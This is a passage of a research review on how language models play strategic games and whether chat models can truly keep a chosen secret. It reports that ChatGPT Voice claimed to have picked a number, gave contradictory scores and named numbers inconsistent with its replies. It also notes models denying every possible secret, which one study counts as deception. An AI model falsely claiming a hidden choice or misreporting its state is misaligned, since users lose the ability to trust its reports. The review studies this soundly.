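| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had used them | Actual regret |
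|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Falcon 40B | 96.2% | 0.056 | 0.973 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

A player who picks among the three moves at random wins, ties and loses equally often, which gives a regret of 1. Llama-2 70B did hardly better than that, although it nearly always predicted its opponent's next move correctly. The program in the first row, which only tallies past moves and scores, did much better.

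One possible explanation is that Llama-2 70B is a base model, trained only to continue text. If the record shows one player always choosing Rock and the other mixing moves, the most likely continuation is that both players continue as before. Following that pattern would lead the model to predict its partner correctly but play badly itself. This explanation also fits the finding that the chat versions of Llama-2 predicted slightly worse than the base versions but played slightly better.

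In one condition, the researchers told a newer model, Llama-3 70B, which move its partner was about to make. Its regret fell from 0.444 to 0.238, and to 0.153 when the prompt also stressed getting the highest score. The model still did worse than the simple program, which had to discover everything by playing. When the researchers also removed the record of earlier rounds, regret rose to 1.275, which is worse than random play. The model knew its partner's move and had the table of scores, so it must have failed to work out the best reply.

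DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B, a model trained to reason before answering, played slightly better than the program but predicted its partner's moves correctly only 63.7 percent of the time. It lost this advantage in play against a tit-for-tat partner, whose moves depended on the model's own. Its regret there was 0.906, compared with 0.224 for the program.

The models that mixed their moves can be defended on game-theoretic grounds, because playing all three moves equally often is the equilibrium strategy in rock-paper-scissors and no opponent can exploit it. Riemer and colleagues accept that this may be ideal when every player is a perfectly rational machine. But people and most AI systems play imperfectly, and a model that ignores their habits misses points it could have won with little risk, such as by playing Paper against an opponent who has played Rock dozens of times in a row.

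### The gap in newer models

Most of the models in that experiment date from 2023 and 2024. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) gives a much better picture of newer ones. It compares how people and models play repeated rock-paper-scissors against bots with fixed strategies, such as playing, 90 percent of the time, whatever beats the opponent's previous move. The researchers used an automated search to find short programs that reproduce each player's choices. The programs that fitted the strongest models tracked the opponent in a more sophisticated way than those that fitted people. The players knew that each bot's strategy was fixed, so they knew there was a pattern to look for.

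Adapting to an opponent can depend as much on memory as on the model. In *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026), model-driven poker players with persistent memory developed detailed accounts of their opponents over long sessions and departed from theoretically optimal play to exploit them. Players without persistent memory showed no opponent modelling. In a single game of Twenty Questions, the questioner can use the transcript as memory, but to learn an answerer's habits over several games, it would need memory that persists between them.

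Other recent results suggest that the gap persists in harder tasks. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts teams of models in a simulated house, where each model has private information and can send only a few messages. To succeed, a model has to work out what its teammates don't know and tell them. On the hard tasks, none of seven leading models completed any task in all three attempts, although on average they correctly answered 45.0 percent of questions about what their teammates knew.

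That comparison makes the gap look clearer than it is, because it compares success in all three of three attempts with an average over single attempts. In single attempts, GPT-5.4 completed 3.3 percent of the hard tasks and passed the belief questions 44.2 percent of the time, which is still a large gap. But on the standard tasks both figures were 17.5 percent, and Gemini-Pro completed more tasks (39.2 percent) than it passed belief questions (27.5 percent). The program that generated the hard tasks worked mainly from examples that leading models had failed, so the low completion rates are partly a result of how the tasks were made.

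The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the difference between literal and functional theory of mind as a knowing-doing gap. That description fits the older models in rock-paper-scissors better than it fits DeepSeek-R1's distilled model and Gemini-Pro, which sometimes chose the right action more often than they could correctly say what the other player knew or would do.

### Twenty Questions against the hardest item

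In most experiments with Twenty Questions, the hidden item is a random draw from a list. *Game of Thought* instead assumes that an opponent picks the item that the questioner will take longest to find. Cui and colleagues want a questioner that does as well as possible in that worst case. If $\pi$ is a complete plan for what to ask after each possible answer, and $T(\pi,s)$ is the number of questions that this plan needs to identify item $s$, the questioner's goal is

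$$\min_{x}\;\max_{s}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim x}\bigl[T(\pi,s)\bigr].$$

Here $x$ gives the probability that the questioner picks each plan. The chooser knows these probabilities but not which plan the questioner will pick. The chooser cannot lie or switch items. The game ends when only one item is left.

The method has four steps, which it repeats before every question:

1. A language model proposes three questions about the remaining items and marks which items would get a "yes" to each. It does the same for the items left after each possible answer, until it has looked three questions ahead.
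2. A program turns the result into a small game, in which the chooser picks one of the remaining items and the questioner picks questions. Where the lookahead stops with $n$ items left, the program assumes that $\log_2 n$ more questions will be needed.
3. A standard solver finds approximately the best probabilities for both sides.
4. The program draws the next question at random, using the questioner's probabilities.

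Suppose six animals remain and the model proposes three questions, each of which gets a "yes" for a different pair of animals. A "yes" leaves two animals and one more question to ask. A "no" leaves four, which take two more. All three questions have the same expected information gain, so a method that maximises this gain has no reason to prefer one or to vary its choice. If it always opens with the same question, the chooser can avoid that question's pair and make every game last three questions. A questioner who picks the opening at random hits the right pair a third of the time, and needs on average

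$$\tfrac13\cdot 2+\tfrac23\cdot 3=\tfrac83$$

questions, whichever animal the chooser picks.

The probabilities need not be equal. In a doctor's version of the game, for example, a slow diagnosis is more dangerous for some diseases than for others, so Cui and colleagues also multiply the number of questions by a weight for the hidden item. Take the earlier example of "Oppenheimer", "Alan Turing" and "A Beautiful Mind", where an item's own question finds it immediately and any other opening takes two questions. If the questioner opens with an item's own question with probability $p$, finding that item takes $2-p$ questions on average. With a weight of 3 for "Oppenheimer" and 2 for the others, the best probabilities make the three expected costs equal:

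$$3(2-p_1)=2(2-p_2)=2(2-p_3),\qquad p_1+p_2+p_3=1.$$

The solution is to open with the "Oppenheimer" question three-quarters of the time and with each of the others one-eighth of the time, which makes the cost 3.75 whichever item the chooser picks. If all the opening questions were equally likely, the chooser could raise the cost to 5 by picking "Oppenheimer".

### Results against earlier methods

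Cui and colleagues ran every method on every item in a list and recorded the item that took the most questions. The main comparison was with Uncertainty of Thoughts, an earlier method that looks ahead in the same way but treats all items as equally likely and maximises the information gained. The table shows the most questions each method needed for any item when GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, supplied them.

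| Method | 136 common things | 128 mixed items | 25 cat and dog breeds | 100 diseases | 59 car faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of Thought | 10.2 | 11.8 | 7.4 | 12.2 | 7.9 |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 11 | 13 | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| Model picks from proposed questions | 12.9 | 14.6 | 9.3 | 16.2 | 11.6 |
| Model asks directly | 13.8 | 16.2 | 7.8 | 16.8 | 12.7 |

Game of Thought also came first on all five lists with an open model, Qwen 2.5 72B. Its lead over Uncertainty of Thoughts was only one or two questions, but it grew when some items carried more weight than others. Game of Thought's weighted worst case was then 16 to 34 percent lower. On the diseases, the two methods took about equally long on average, so guarding against bad cases added little to the average length.

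All the methods needed more questions than perfect halving, which takes seven for 128 items. This was partly because the model did not always propose a question that split the items evenly. The short lookahead also added questions. When the researchers built the entire game for the 25 breeds, which took five to six hours, the worst case fell from 7.4 questions to 5.64.

The strategic reasoning in these results comes from the added solver. The language model proposes questions and sorts items, and the solver works out how to choose among the questions unpredictably. When GPT-4.1 had to choose from the same proposals itself, its worst-case game was longer on every list. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* describes a similar division of labour for cooperative tasks. A separate module estimates how deeply the partner reasons from their past actions, uses this to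 predict their next action, and passes the prediction to the model that chooses what to do.

Game of Thought doesn't adapt to the player it faces, either. It protects the questioner against the worst that any chooser could do. If Ben picked the octopus ten games in a row, Game of Thought would start the eleventh with the same probabilities as the first. This is the equilibrium approach that Riemer and colleagues contrast with functional theory of mind.

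The experiments also leave out much of what a real opponent could do. The answers came from the same sorting of items that the algorithm planned with, so the answerer and questioner never disagreed about a fact. Cui and colleagues did this because misclassified items often forced the game to restart when a separate model answered.

### Even splits by spelling

The first version of the prompt for Game of Thought told the model to divide the items into two groups that differed in size by at most one. GPT-4.1 sometimes did this by asking about the items' names instead of the items themselves, such as whether a name began with a letter from A to M, whether it was longer than seven characters, or whether a breed's name was a single word. Potash later saw newer models use the alphabet this way without that instruction.

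Cui and colleagues considered these spelling questions unnatural and hard for people to answer, so they wrote a second prompt that told the model to avoid them, and used it for the results in the table. When GPT-4.1 asked directly, its worst case on the 128 mixed items was 12.9 questions with the first prompt and 16.2 with the second. With Game of Thought, its worst case was 9.2 with the first prompt and 11.8 with the second. Spelling questions probably account for some of the difference, but the second prompt also dropped the instruction to split the items evenly.

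A question about spelling weakens the chooser's position, because a questioner can use the alphabet to divide almost any list of names. This is reliable only if both players use the same name for the object. An answerer thinking of a sofa will mislead a questioner who has it listed as "couch", so to avoid this the questioner has to consider what the other player would call it.

### Deliberately wrong answers

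An answerer who is allowed to lie can make the game much harder than one who can only choose the item. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) presented an early test of this, a version of Twenty Questions called BrainKing, in *Do Large Language Models have Problem-Solving Capability under Incomplete Information Scenarios?* The questioner receives a category as a hint and has 20 questions. In the hard mode, two of the answers are wrong because they describe a similar item instead of the hidden one. The questioner's prompt includes a warning that this will happen but doesn't identify the wrong answers.

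In one game, the hidden item was a guitar and the decoy was a violin. GPT-4 asked whether the instrument was typically played with a bow, and the answer was yes. It was later told that the instrument was common in rock music and had frets. It then disregarded the answer about the bow and guessed an electric guitar, which counted as correct.

The table shows how often five of the 11 models found the item as the number of wrong answers increased, with the same kind of hint throughout.

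| Questioner | No wrong answers | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.9% | 78.8% | 68.4% | 62.5% |
| Claude 2 | 85.4% | 68.3% | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.8% | 63.7% | 55.2% | 45.7% |
| Llama-2 70B | 68.4% | 55.7% | 46.6% | 40.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 32.2% | 17.4% | 8.0% | 3.3% |

GPT-4 coped well with two wrong answers, but it needed an average of 15.8 questions instead of 5.6. When every answer was right but the hint was a very broad starting category, GPT-4 found only 51.2 percent of the items, fewer than it found with a good hint and four wrong answers.

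Chen and colleagues also had GPT-4 read the games and judge whether each questioner recovered after being misled. Most models recovered more often than they won. So a model could realise that an answer was wrong and still fail to find the item, just as a model could predict Rock and still not play Paper. These judgements call for some caution because GPT-4 also answered the questions and was one of the players.

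Later work on questioning has mostly dealt with answers that are wrong by accident. Grand and colleagues give every answer in Battleship the same 10 percent chance of error. In BrainKing, that rule would mean that each answer distinguishing the guitar from the violin multiplies the odds of the instrument it fits by nine. Two lies in a row would make the violin 81 times as likely as the guitar. Two truthful answers would bring them level again, and a third would make the guitar nine times as likely as the violin. The guitar would eventually be favoured, but the rule doesn't use the most helpful clue, that both lies pointed to the same instrument.

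*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) tested seven newer models on 324 scenarios with an unreliable partner. In each scenario, the model decides three times whether to rely on the partner, check its work, help it or take over, and every choice has a stated cost. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice 99.0 percent of the time, and the other six models did so 80.9 to 93.2 percent of the time.

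The six weaker models usually reacted to the evidence but often chose the wrong action. In one scenario, the best choice was a basic contract after the partner succeeded and a pay-for-performance contract after it failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the pay-for-performance contract after a success and a still more expensive guarantee after a failure. They were right to become more careful after the failure, but they bought too much protection both times. Models also bought information that they could not use. In 32 situations where checking the partner was not worth the price, Gemini paid for a check 26 times and Claude Sonnet 5 paid 29 times.

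The partners in Chu and Huang's experiment fail according to rules stated in the prompt, and the lies in BrainKing follow a fixed procedure. Neither experiment includes a skilled liar, who would choose each lie based on what the questioner believed at the time.

### Giving away too much

A player can also lose by saying something true that reveals too much. In Guess Who the answerer can rarely do this, because "yes" and "no" reveal only what the questioner asked about. The best evidence comes from The Chameleon, which is not a yes-or-no game.

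Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, had four models play The Chameleon. All four players see the same 16 words. Three also know which word is the secret, but the fourth, the chameleon, doesn't, and the informed players don't know who the chameleon is. Each player in turn says one word related to the secret, and then all four vote on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if the vote picks someone else, or if it is caught but then guesses the secret.

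An informed player therefore needs a one-word clue that the other informed players will recognise but that won't help the chameleon. Choosing it requires a second-order belief, because the player has to consider what someone who sees the 16 words but doesn't know the secret would conclude from the clue. Nobody has to lie, unlike when a model denies its secret under threat.

The table shows the results of 100 games for each model, with the same model in all four seats.

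| Model | Chameleon caught | Caught chameleon guessed the secret | Informed players won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 96% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 91% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 92% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 86% | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 71% | 11% |

The informed players would have won more often by ignoring the secret. If they said nothing useful and all voted for the first player, they would catch the chameleon a quarter of the time, and it would then guess the secret wrong 15 times out of 16. They would win $\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac{15}{16}$ of their games, or 23 percent. The models could not agree on this strategy beforehand, but the result would be the same if everyone voted at random.

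GPT-4.1 could guess the secret about 85 percent of the time from the first informed player's one-word clue alone, and about 95 percent of the time from all three clues. Later speakers revealed less. Karabag and colleagues suggest that these models may have detected that the earlier clues were too revealing and changed their approach.

GPT-5 had the worst record as an informed player partly because it was so good as the chameleon. It guessed the secret in every game in which the others caught it, so it could clearly work out what a clue revealed, but it did not use that ability effectively when choosing its own clues. A model can evidently be good at interpreting other players' clues without being good at hiding the secret in its own, just as it can predict an opponent's move in rock-paper-scissors without responding well.

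Telling the models to be cryptic helped very little. With that instruction, Llama's chameleon guessed the secret 68 percent of the time instead of 86, but the informed players also caught it half as often, and their win rate rose only from 6 to 7 percent. Karabag and colleagues then found a direction in the internal activity of the two open models, Llama and Qwen3, that corresponded to how much the instructions told them to reveal, and pushed the activity along it towards concealment. Llama's chameleon then guessed the secret 48 percent of the time, and the informed players won 11 percent of their games. For Qwen3, the figures were 56 and 18 percent.

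When asked, both models could therefore give more guarded clues than they did without instruction. Llama's internal activity without instruction corresponded to a medium level of openness. Karabag and colleagues take this as a sign that it aimed for a balance but underestimated how much the others could infer. That would be an error about another player's knowledge, but the experimenters never asked the models what they thought the chameleon had learned.

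## Why can a chat model claim a secret it does not have?

A language model can write "I've thought of something" without having picked anything, because in ordinary text that is the natural reply to "Think of an object, but don't tell me what it is." A person who says this has usually chosen an object, but a chat model may have no object to go back to. In many systems, the model carries only the conversation from one message to the next, and the user can read that conversation.

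### An object that nobody chose

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a chat model answering in Twenty Questions makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones, without settling on an object at the start. All the objects that fit remain possible, in what the paper calls a superposition, and each answer removes some of them. When the questioner gives up, the model names one of the objects that are left.

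Suppose the answers show that the object is a sea animal without a backbone, and the model says it was thinking of an octopus. Some chat programs let the user discard the last reply and generate a new one. If the model had picked the octopus before the first question, the new reply should name the octopus again. Shanahan and colleagues predict that it will sometimes name a different animal that also fits the answers, such as a crab.

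If the model named a different animal, that would be good evidence that it had no fixed choice. But naming the octopus every time would prove little, because the octopus may be the most likely ending to that conversation.

The argument applies to a model with nowhere to keep private notes. Shanahan and colleagues add in a footnote that a model could avoid the problem by recording an object in a monologue hidden from the user, or by writing it in encoded form in the visible chat.

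### Where a secret could be stored

A chat model calculates each reply from the text it receives, so a secret picked on the first turn must be stored somewhere the model can read it on the second. In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Uygar Ege Kocakir and H. Fatih Ugurdag go through the places where it could be stored.

The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, cannot hold the secret because all users share them and they stay the same during a conversation. The transcript lasts from turn to turn, but the user can read it too. Writing a secret such as "octopus" there would reveal it, and a code that the model can reliably read on every turn may be easy for the user to break.

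The user never sees the cache, but the model cannot use it to make a random secret choice. The cache holds intermediate results for text the model has already processed, which saves the server from computing them again. These results depend only on that text and the model's weights, so a server can delete them and recompute them without losing any information. Chance enters only when the system draws the next word, or piece of a word, from the model's probabilities, and whatever it draws becomes part of the text. If the model leaned towards the octopus without writing it down, it would therefore lean the same way whenever a conversation began with exactly the same text.

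Long-term memory features, such as ChatGPT's, save facts about the user for later conversations. Users can inspect the saved facts, and the features are not designed to hold the state of a game.

Hidden reasoning is the best candidate for where a chat model could keep a secret. Before replying "I've thought of something", the model can write "I'll pick an octopus" where the user does not see it. This works only if the system includes that note in the model's input on later turns.

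### Which systems keep hidden reasoning?

For a long time, systems commonly discarded a model's reasoning between turns. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the GPT-5.5 period, describes a conversation in which each step carries over the messages but not the reasoning. A model could pick an octopus in its reasoning on the first turn and have no record of it on the second.

The main companies have since changed this in their developer interfaces. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, GPT-5.6 models use reasoning from all earlier turns by default, while older models use only the current turn's. Anthropic's *Context windows* and Google's *Thought Signatures* describe similar changes.

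| Company | Models that use reasoning from earlier turns | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 family | link each request to the previous one, or send the reasoning back |
| Anthropic | Opus from 4.5, Sonnet from 4.6, Haiku 5.5, and all Fable and Mythos models | send the reasoning back with the conversation |
| Google | Gemini from 3.5 Flash | send back an encrypted record of the reasoning |

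OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* confirms that GPT-6 models also support this feature. Kocakir and Ugurdag say developers have to opt in to OpenAI's version, but it is the default for GPT-5.6.

OpenAI returns the reasoning to the developer's program in encrypted form, and OpenAI's *Conversation state* explains how to send it back with the next message. The program can therefore pass a secret in that reasoning back to the model without being able to read it.

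Even systems that normally keep a model's reasoning can lose it. Anthropic's *Release notes* warn that if a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.2 to any model other than Mythos 5.2, the interface drops Fable's reasoning without an error. Chat programs such as claude.ai may also drop the oldest part of a long conversation, which would include a secret picked at the start. For openly available models, whether the reasoning is kept can depend on a server setting. The hosting company Fireworks AI describes one setting that removes the reasoning at each new user message and another that preserves it.

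These documents cover developer interfaces, and a consumer app may work differently. Kocakir and Ugurdag found no documentation of whether consumer voice products keep the model's reasoning from one turn to the next.

Keeping the reasoning helps only if the model names the item in it. Many current models set their own amount of reasoning, and a request to think of an object looks easy. A model might skip the reasoning, or note that the user wants to play Twenty Questions without naming an object.

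### Why the visible record is not enough

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent that sees only the public record of a conversation cannot both leave open what its secret is and answer from one fixed secret.

An example with two remaining characters and one question shows why. Suppose a model takes Ben's place in the four-face game of Guess Who, and its answers so far have left Anita and Sam. Nora asks whether the character wears glasses. Of the two, only Sam does. Let $p$ be the probability that the model says yes.

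1. If the model picked Sam at the start, it has to say yes, so $p$ must be 1.
2. If it picked Anita, it has to say no, so $p$ must be 0.
3. The model works out its reply from the record and the new question. Both are the same whichever face it picked, since the record fits Anita and Sam equally well. There is therefore only one value of $p$.
4. No value of $p$ is both 1 and 0, so the model cannot answer correctly in both cases.

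Answering at random doesn't help. Suppose the model gives the answer that is right for Sam and wrong for Anita with probability $p$. Its chance of a wrong answer is then $1-p$ if the secret is Sam and $p$ if it is Anita, and these always add up to 1. A model that tosses a coin is wrong half the time in either case.

The general proof has the same steps. Write $H_{t-1}$ for the public record before turn $t$, $q_t$ for the new question, and $q_t(s)$ for the correct reply if the secret is $s$. As long as two secrets $s$ and $s'$ fit the record, and a question separates them,

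$$q_t(s) \neq q_t(s').$$

The agent draws its reply from a single distribution $\pi(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, q_t)$, which does not depend on the secret. If two possible secrets require different replies, the agent would have to give probability 1 to both, which is impossible. The agent could avoid this by putting the secret in the public record, but then the secret would no longer be open.

The proof assumes that the model could have picked either face. A model that always picked Sam could work out its choice again on every turn and answer correctly without storing anything, while a reader of the record would still see two possibilities. Such a model would be a poor opponent for anyone who knew its habit, but it would meet Baldelli and colleagues' definition of consistency, which, taken literally, only requires the replies to match some fixed secret. The theorem therefore also has to assume that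 the agent does not always make the same choice in the same conversation.

The theorem also allows for a model that never contradicts itself. If the model says that the character wears glasses, only Sam is left, and it can continue as if it had picked Sam from the start. Nora would not notice that the model had no secret character until its answer left only Sam.

### How soon does a missing secret show?

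Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated Bulls-and-Cows, a number game similar to Mastermind, to find out how quickly a player without a secret gets caught. The host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits and no leading zero, which gives $9\cdot9\cdot8\cdot7\cdot6 = 27{,}216$ possibilities. After each guess, the host reports how many digits are in the right place (+) and how many belong elsewhere (−). If the number is 12345, the guess 12385 scores +4 and the guess 45987 scores −2.

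This feedback is numeric, while Guess Who and Twenty Questions use yes-or-no answers. A first guess can receive 20 different replies, which carry 3.06 bits on average, compared with at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no answer. With an honest host, the median number of remaining possibilities fell to 3,864 after the first guess, then to 542, 53.5, 5 and finally 1 after the fifth. A host without a secret therefore loses its freedom to improvise sooner here than in a yes-or-no game, so the contradiction rates below do not apply directly to those games.

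The simulated guesser always guessed a random number consistent with all the replies so far. One host had no secret and ignored earlier guesses and replies, giving each reply as often as an honest host would give it to a first guess. After two turns, no possible number fitted this host's replies in 12 percent of games. This rose to 52 percent after four turns, 79 percent after five and 100 percent by the seventh.

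Other hosts took the history into account on most turns and ignored it on the rest.

| Turns on which the host respected the history | Games with a contradiction |
|---|---|
| 80% | 41% |
| 90% | 24% |
| 95% | 12% |

A host that uses the history on 95 percent of turns will ignore it at least once in about a quarter of six-turn games. About half as many games contained a contradiction, probably because some numbers usually still fit all the replies after an early lapse. Once no number fits, later replies cannot remove the contradiction.

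### A host that never contradicts itself

A host with no secret can also play without contradicting itself. On each turn it picks a random number from those that still fit its earlier replies, answers as if that were the secret, and then forgets it. Kocakir and Ugurdag show that nobody can tell this host from an honest one by the outcomes of games.

The reason is a short calculation. Let $C_t$ be the candidate set after turn $t$, with all 27,216 numbers in $C_0$. An honest host that picked its number at random gives a particular series of $T$ replies exactly when its number is in $C_T$, so the probability of that series is $|C_T|/|C_0|$. The forgetful host gives each reply with probability $|C_t|/|C_{t-1}|$, the share of remaining numbers that would produce it. Multiplying these over the whole game gives

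$$\frac{|C_1|}{|C_0|}\cdot\frac{|C_2|}{|C_1|}\cdots\frac{|C_T|}{|C_{T-1}|}=\frac{|C_T|}{|C_0|},$$

which is the same probability. In 300 simulated games with each host, the guesser needed an average of 5.92 guesses against both.

A host that avoids contradictions may still cheat by never choosing a secret. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that picks no number and always gives the reply that leaves the most numbers possible. Its games lasted 8.37 guesses on average, 41 percent longer, and only 2 of 300 ended before the eighth guess. The item chooser in *Game of Thought*, by contrast, could pick a hard item but had to keep it. In a yes-or-no game, such a host would gain no advantage against a questioner who always splits the candidates exactly in half, because either answer would leave the same number of candidates.

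### Five games against ChatGPT Voice

On November 26, 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls-and-Cows in Turkish against ChatGPT Voice, the spoken version of OpenAI's chatbot. A web page read the guesses aloud to a phone, and an experimenter typed in ChatGPT's spoken replies. Like the simulated guesser, the page chose each guess at random from the numbers still consistent with the replies. At the end, it gave up and asked what the number had been.

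ChatGPT said at the start of each of the five games that it had picked a number. In every game, its replies eventually ruled out all possible numbers, which appears as a zero in the table.

| Game | Numbers left after each reply | Number named at the end | Replies it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,864, 186, 3, 0 | 12450 | 8 of 8 |
| 2 | 3,864, 186, 18, 2, 0 | 46780 | 5 of 6 |
| 3 | 7,020, 1,082, 220, 30, 0 | 63751 | 4 of 5 |
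| 4 | 6,864, 810, 167, 20, 2, 1, 0 | 34785 | 5 of 7 |
| 5 | 1,272, 159, 20, 5, 2, 0 | none, said it had forgotten | – |

At first ChatGPT's replies looked like an honest host's, and the possibilities shrank at about the usual rate. In the fourth game, the first six replies left 73685 as the only possible number. When the page guessed it, the only consistent reply was +5, a win, but ChatGPT's reply was +2. In the fifth game its reply was "+1−3" five times in a row, which suggests that it was repeating itself instead of scoring the guesses.

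No number fitted all of ChatGPT's replies, so any number it named had to contradict at least one of them. The numbers it named contradicted between four and eight. Shanahan and colleagues had imagined a model that finishes by naming something consistent with all its answers, and ChatGPT Voice did much worse. Its results best matched a simulated host that respected the history on only about 30 percent of turns, though rates up to 60 percent were also plausible.

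Contradictions alone don't prove that ChatGPT had no number. A host that held a number but miscounted the matching digits would soon contradict itself too. Five games cannot fully separate the two explanations, though the miscounting would have to be extreme to explain the first game. If 12450 had been the secret from the start, ChatGPT scored all eight guesses wrongly. A fork test can avoid the scoring problem because the tester asks about the secret directly in copies of the same conversation.

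The sample is also small, from one account on one day. Because ChatGPT's long-term memory was on, later games could have drawn on earlier ones, even though each took place in a new chat. The contradictions still appeared every time, so the memory feature did not let ChatGPT reliably store its number.

### Sealing the secret

Kocakir and Ugurdag propose taking the secret out of the model's hands. Their method has four steps:

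1. A server draws the number at random, along with a long random string called a salt, and stores both where the model cannot read them.
2. The server runs the salt and number through a hash function, which turns them into a short fingerprint. The user receives the fingerprint before the first guess.
3. After each guess, a program on the server computes the score, and the model only reads it out.
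4. At the end, the server reveals the number and the salt. The user's program computes the fingerprint again and checks that it matches.

The salt keeps the fingerprint from revealing the number. Without it, a user could compute the fingerprints of all 27,216 numbers and see which one matched. A host also can't switch numbers later, because finding another number and salt with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. Once the user knows the number, they can also check every score, so the host that prolongs its games by never picking a number would be caught.

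In a voice game, the model would read out only the first eight characters of the fingerprint, while the app shows all of it. The full version matters because eight characters allow only about 4.3 billion fingerprints, few enough for a dishonest host to find a salt that makes a different number match.

A simpler remedy is to put the number in a hidden instruction that the model reads on every turn. The model then has a fixed secret, but it still has to score the guesses itself, it might reveal the number when asked, and the user can't check anything. If a system offers neither option, Kocakir and Ugurdag think the assistant should say before the game that it can't hold a secret and offer to guess instead.

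The full method would be harder to use in Twenty Questions. A program can compare digits, and it could answer most Guess Who questions from a table of the characters' features. But a question such as "Would you find it in a kitchen?" needs general knowledge, so a model would have to see the item to answer. The fingerprint could still show that the item stayed the same, but it would not guarantee correct answers.

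### What a missing secret does to a theory of mind test

In most of the experiments described so far, the questioner was looking for an item that existed, because the experimenters chose one and gave it to the answering model, or because a person answered the questions.

When the answering model picks the item itself, there may be no item for the questioner to find. In the fourth ChatGPT game, the guesser named the only number that fitted every reply and still didn't win. A scorer who looked only at the result would blame the guesser, who had made no mistake. An experimenter could also test mind-reading by asking a questioner what its opponent is thinking of. If the opponent has no fixed item, there is no right answer to grade the reply against.

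The answerer's theory of mind is also hard to test. An answerer normally knows something the other player doesn't, like the child watching Sally. But a model that has only the transcript and no secret item has seen the same questions and answers as the questioner, so it has no extra knowledge to set aside.

Consistent answers are also harder to interpret. Ben only has to look at his card, but a model without an item has to work out which items its earlier answers still allow, which is normally the questioner's job. If it never contradicts itself, it has tracked the candidate set well but has not kept a secret. The answers alone don't show which ability the model used, so an experimenter testing secret-keeping has to know what the model stored or find a way to check whether its choice was already fixed.

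## What happens when a model is asked which secret it chose?

When a user asks a chat model which secret it chose, the model will usually name one, even if it never stored a choice. Researchers can show this by copying the conversation and questioning each copy separately, because the copies often give answers that don't all fit any single secret. Some models deny every possible secret. One research team counts this as deception, but models also do it when they have no motive to deceive.

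### Questioning copies of one conversation

In an ordinary game, a model without a secret can stay consistent by fitting each answer to the earlier ones. The fork test prevents this because the copies cannot see each other's answers.

Suppose a model is answering in the four-face game of Guess Who. It says that it has picked a character, and its answers so far have left Anita and Sam. The test then has four steps:

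1. The experimenter saves the conversation at this point.
2. The experimenter makes two copies of it.
3. One copy receives the question "Is it Anita?" and the other receives "Is it Sam?"
4. The experimenter compares the replies.

If the model has settled on one character and answers truthfully, exactly one copy will say yes, because two yeses or two noes would contradict each other. Nobody can run this test on a person, because a person cannot return to the moment before the question.

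The forum post *There is no one there* describes a simple version of this test by Gunnar Zarncke. A Mistral model said it had secretly chosen a whole number between 1 and 100, and copies of the conversation then continued with different questions. In one copy the model said its number was greater than fifty, and in another it said the number was fifty or less. The post treats this as evidence against consciousness in language models. One commenter replied that a person who woke with no memory of the previous day and read in a transcript that they had picked a number could not name it either. Zarncke no longer thinks the experiment reveals much about consciousness.

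A model that always makes the same choice can also pass this test without storing anything, and many models do favour particular choices. When Baldelli and colleagues had models reveal their secret words in Hangman, OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS 20B named "python" most often, and the larger GPT-OSS 120B strongly favoured "planet".

Hidden reasoning can also make a model look as if it had remembered something. *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (2025) tested this with a number trick. The model is told to think of four numbers, repeat them to make eight, move some of them around, set one aside and remove others until only one is left. The steps guarantee that the last number equals the one set aside. Among models that answered without reasoning first, the best gave matching numbers in 26 percent of trials. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did so in all 150. But it could have picked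 the four numbers after the final question and worked through the steps then, so its perfect score doesn't show that it had numbers in mind from the start.

### Asking for the secret after every turn

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked a model to secretly choose one item from a list of ten numbers, or of ten unrelated things such as a panda and the Eiffel Tower. The model then answered yes-or-no questions for five turns. After each turn, the experimenters copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model which item it had chosen. The main game continued without this exchange, so the model never saw the choices it had stated in the copies.

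In most conditions, the models changed their answer at least once in every game. GPT-4o changed its stated choice on 43 percent of turns with numbers and 23 percent with the other items. The models' choices stayed stable only when the experimenters put the chosen item into the conversation.

Luo and colleagues interpret these statements as the model's internal belief about its secret, and changes in the statements as a sign that this belief drifts. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that asking the question may cause the model to choose. The model reads the question before answering, so its answer shows which item it favours now and doesn't establish that it had chosen one earlier.

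Shkolnikov tested this with two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He gave each model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every game, so no game could contain a choice that differed from the others. When Shkolnikov later asked for the choice, the answers were spread across the ten options and changed between turns, much as in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

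In another condition, the instructions told the model its secret choice, for example number 8. Both models then assigned about 99.9 percent probability to that option, and the drift fell to essentially zero. The models could thus stick to a secret given in their instructions, and their answers changed in the other games because the instructions didn't give them one.

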